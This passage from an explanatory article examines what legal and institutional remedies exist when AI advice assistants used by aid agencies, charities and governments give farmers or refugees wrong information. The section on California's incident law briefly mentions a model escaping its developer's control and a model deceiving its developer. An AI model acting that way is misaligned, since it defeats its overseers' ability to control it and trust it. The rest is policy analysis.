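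**Kenya.** The farmer can also ask for her data and file a complaint with Kenya's data protection commissioner, who has 90 days to deal with it. Kenya's constitution gives consumers a right to services of reasonable quality and to compensation for harm from defects. A court would have to decide whether that covers free advice from an AI assistant. Kenyan courts have been willing to hear cases against foreign technology companies, and in 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that content moderators could sue Meta there. A farmer who lost a small crop could hardly afford to bring such a case alone.

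If a Danish charity ran the advice line from Copenhagen, she might have more rights. The wording of the AI Act covers deployers based in the EU, and EU data protection law can cover an EU organisation's work with people elsewhere. She could then complain to a regulator in Denmark, but somebody would have to tell her that she could. She would still have no special right to correct farming advice, because the Act does not treat it as high-risk.

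Ordinary negligence law may deal with an AI assistant's bad advice better than AI-specific law does. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, because its website chatbot had misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chat and a loss that was easy to calculate, and he could use a cheap online tribunal. A farmer who sprayed her beans on a voice assistant's advice would have to prove what it told her weeks earlier and that the spray, rather than drought, killed them. The Canadian decision also doesn't bind courts in Greece or Kenya.

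New EU product liability rules apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product and can make it easier to claim for injury or damaged property. But they cover only products supplied commercially, so a charity's free service may fall outside them. They also do not cover someone whose only loss is a missed legal deadline.

**The UN.** The refugee with the wrong payment date has the weakest position. Under a 1946 treaty, national courts cannot hear a case against the UN unless it waives its immunity. Without this immunity, a hostile government could use its courts to seize food or punish an agency for helping its opponents. In return, the treaty requires the UN to provide another way to settle private claims.

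That promise was tested in Haiti, where UN peacekeepers introduced cholera in 2010 and the epidemic killed nearly 10,000 people. When victims sought compensation, the UN declared their claims "not receivable". An American appeals court upheld the UN's immunity in 2016. That December, the secretary-general apologised and proposed $400 million to fight cholera and help the victims, but governments gave only a small part of it. Someone who walked to a closed payment office has little hope of a hearing when people who lost relatives could not get one.

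Immunity does not automatically protect the private vendor or local charity that runs the assistant for the agency. A user might sue the vendor or charity instead of the agency, but she would first have to find out which organization it is. She can also complain to the agency, but its hotline may be slow or fail to answer.

### Do the American incident laws help?

Many base models come from companies in California, which has required large developers to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. Members of the public can also report such incidents to the state, so a charity in Kenya might hope to use the system.

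The law covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without real human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The law also covers dangerous theft of a model and some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

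If 420 farmers each lost a $500 crop because of a wrong dose, the damage would be $210,000, about one five-thousandth of the financial threshold. Even if bad medical advice killed more than 50 people, it would not obviously fit any of the listed kinds of harm. So the main obstacle is the type of harm rather than its location abroad. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is also aimed at catastrophic harm, and neither law was designed to find out whether a model gives poor advice in Swahili.

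### A panel that can investigate but not order

The World Bank also has broad legal protection, but it has given outsiders a formal way to complain. After protests over a dam it was financing in India, its board created the Inspection Panel in 1993. Two or more people who believe that a Bank-financed project has harmed them, or is likely to, can ask the panel to investigate whether the Bank broke its own policies. They can keep their names confidential. The panel's three members report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they examine.

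The panel can have a large effect. In 2015 the Bank cancelled its funding for a road project in Uganda after residents complained about the contractor's workers, some of whom had sexually abused girls. But cancelling a project does not compensate anyone, and can leave people with a half-built road. The Bank later paid for separate help for the children.

The panel can't award damages, order the Bank to change a project or judge the government that borrowed the money. Investigations need the board's approval and may take more than a year. Complainants must link the harm to the Bank's failure to follow a policy, so the panel can't act merely because a project gave someone bad advice.

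Aid donors could set up a similar panel for AI assistants. Two users, or a local organisation acting for them, could ask it to investigate a deployer that refused to correct an error. The panel would need access to conversations and the right to publish its findings, and donors would have to promise to reply publicly. It would be much too slow to correct a wrong dose in planting season. It would be most useful against a deployer that kept ignoring the same problem, such as poor answers in one language.

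### Who would pay, and who could compel?

A funder can compel a charity more easily than any of these bodies can, because it can withhold the next payment. The grant could require the deployer to have independent experts check a random sample of answers in every language, to publish the error rates, and to correct or block any dangerous answer within a day. Checking 300 answers in each of eight languages would cost about $22,000, or 4.4% of a $500,000 grant.

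The funder should add the cost of the checks to the grant, or the charity may pay for them by cutting staff who answer users. The funder also has to be willing to act when the charity breaks a promise. If the only penalty is to end the grant, the funder may overlook the breach to avoid closing a service that people need. A smaller penalty, such as refusing to pay for a new language until the existing ones pass their checks, would be easier to impose. Users would still depend on the funder, since they are not parties to the contract and normally can't enforce it.

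A toolkit from the digital rights group Access Now could help with the contract between a deployer and its vendor. Coppi's *Suggested foundations for a digital service framework in the algorithmic age* recommends clauses that require the vendor to disclose its use of AI, accept liability for AI errors and let the customer leave safely if the system changes. The agreement would also penalize the vendor for breaches and give people harmed by them ways to seek a remedy.

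The toolkit's worked example concerns a charity that gives refugees legal help. An update to its data collection software begins sending information to the supplier's own servers. The charity isolates the software, asks the supplier to switch off the new feature and learns that this is impossible. It then moves to another supplier that its staff had already identified, and tells the people affected how to get help. The example realistically shows how hard it is to refuse an update. But it deals with leaking data, and the toolkit offers much less help with finding wrong advice. It tells programme staff to create feedback channels for AI systems but doesn't explain how to make them work.

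Coppi offers the toolkit as building blocks that any organisation can adapt, but it divides the work among five departments, including procurement, legal and data protection. A charity with one engineer and a part-time accountant does not have all five, though a large UN agency does. Many organisations have not written any rules yet. Vinck and Pham (2026), in *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*, point out that in the survey where nearly all aid workers had tried AI tools, only 22% said their organisation had a formal AI policy. They want binding duties, including audits, incident procedures and a right for people to contest decisions, but do not specify who would enforce them. Vinck and Pham co-founded KoboToolbox, a widely used data collection tool to which they are now adding AI, so these duties would apply to them too.

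Small charities could share the cost of checking AI assistants. SAFE AI, a project funded by the British government, is developing common standards and ways of testing AI for humanitarian work. Its partners are the Alan Turing Institute, Humanitarian AI Advisory and the CDAC Network, an alliance of organisations that work on communication with people in crises. If 20 charities used the same base model in the same eight languages, they could split the cost of a $22,000 test and pay $1,100 each. Each would still have to check its own documents and instructions, where many errors arise.

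A shared scheme can also employ experts in languages that no single charity uses enough to hire its own. But a charity that expects its assistant to fail can stay out, unless donors refuse to fund assistants that have not passed. Some donors already ask for the aid sector's main accountability standard, so this would not be a new kind of demand. The scheme would need to retest assistants after major updates, because an earlier certificate is weak evidence of how an updated model will answer.

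None of this would have much effect on a government that pays for its own assistant. Bharat-VISTAAR has no foreign donor to threaten withdrawal, but it is subject to India's right-to-information law, the same law that helped people get their ration cards. A farmers' union could ask the agriculture ministry how many answers experts had checked in each language and how many were wrong. The ministry normally has 30 days to reply. The law covers only information that the government holds, though, so if nobody has checked the answers, the union will learn only that. It could take that reply to a member of parliament or a journalist, and ask farmers to phone the line and record the answers.
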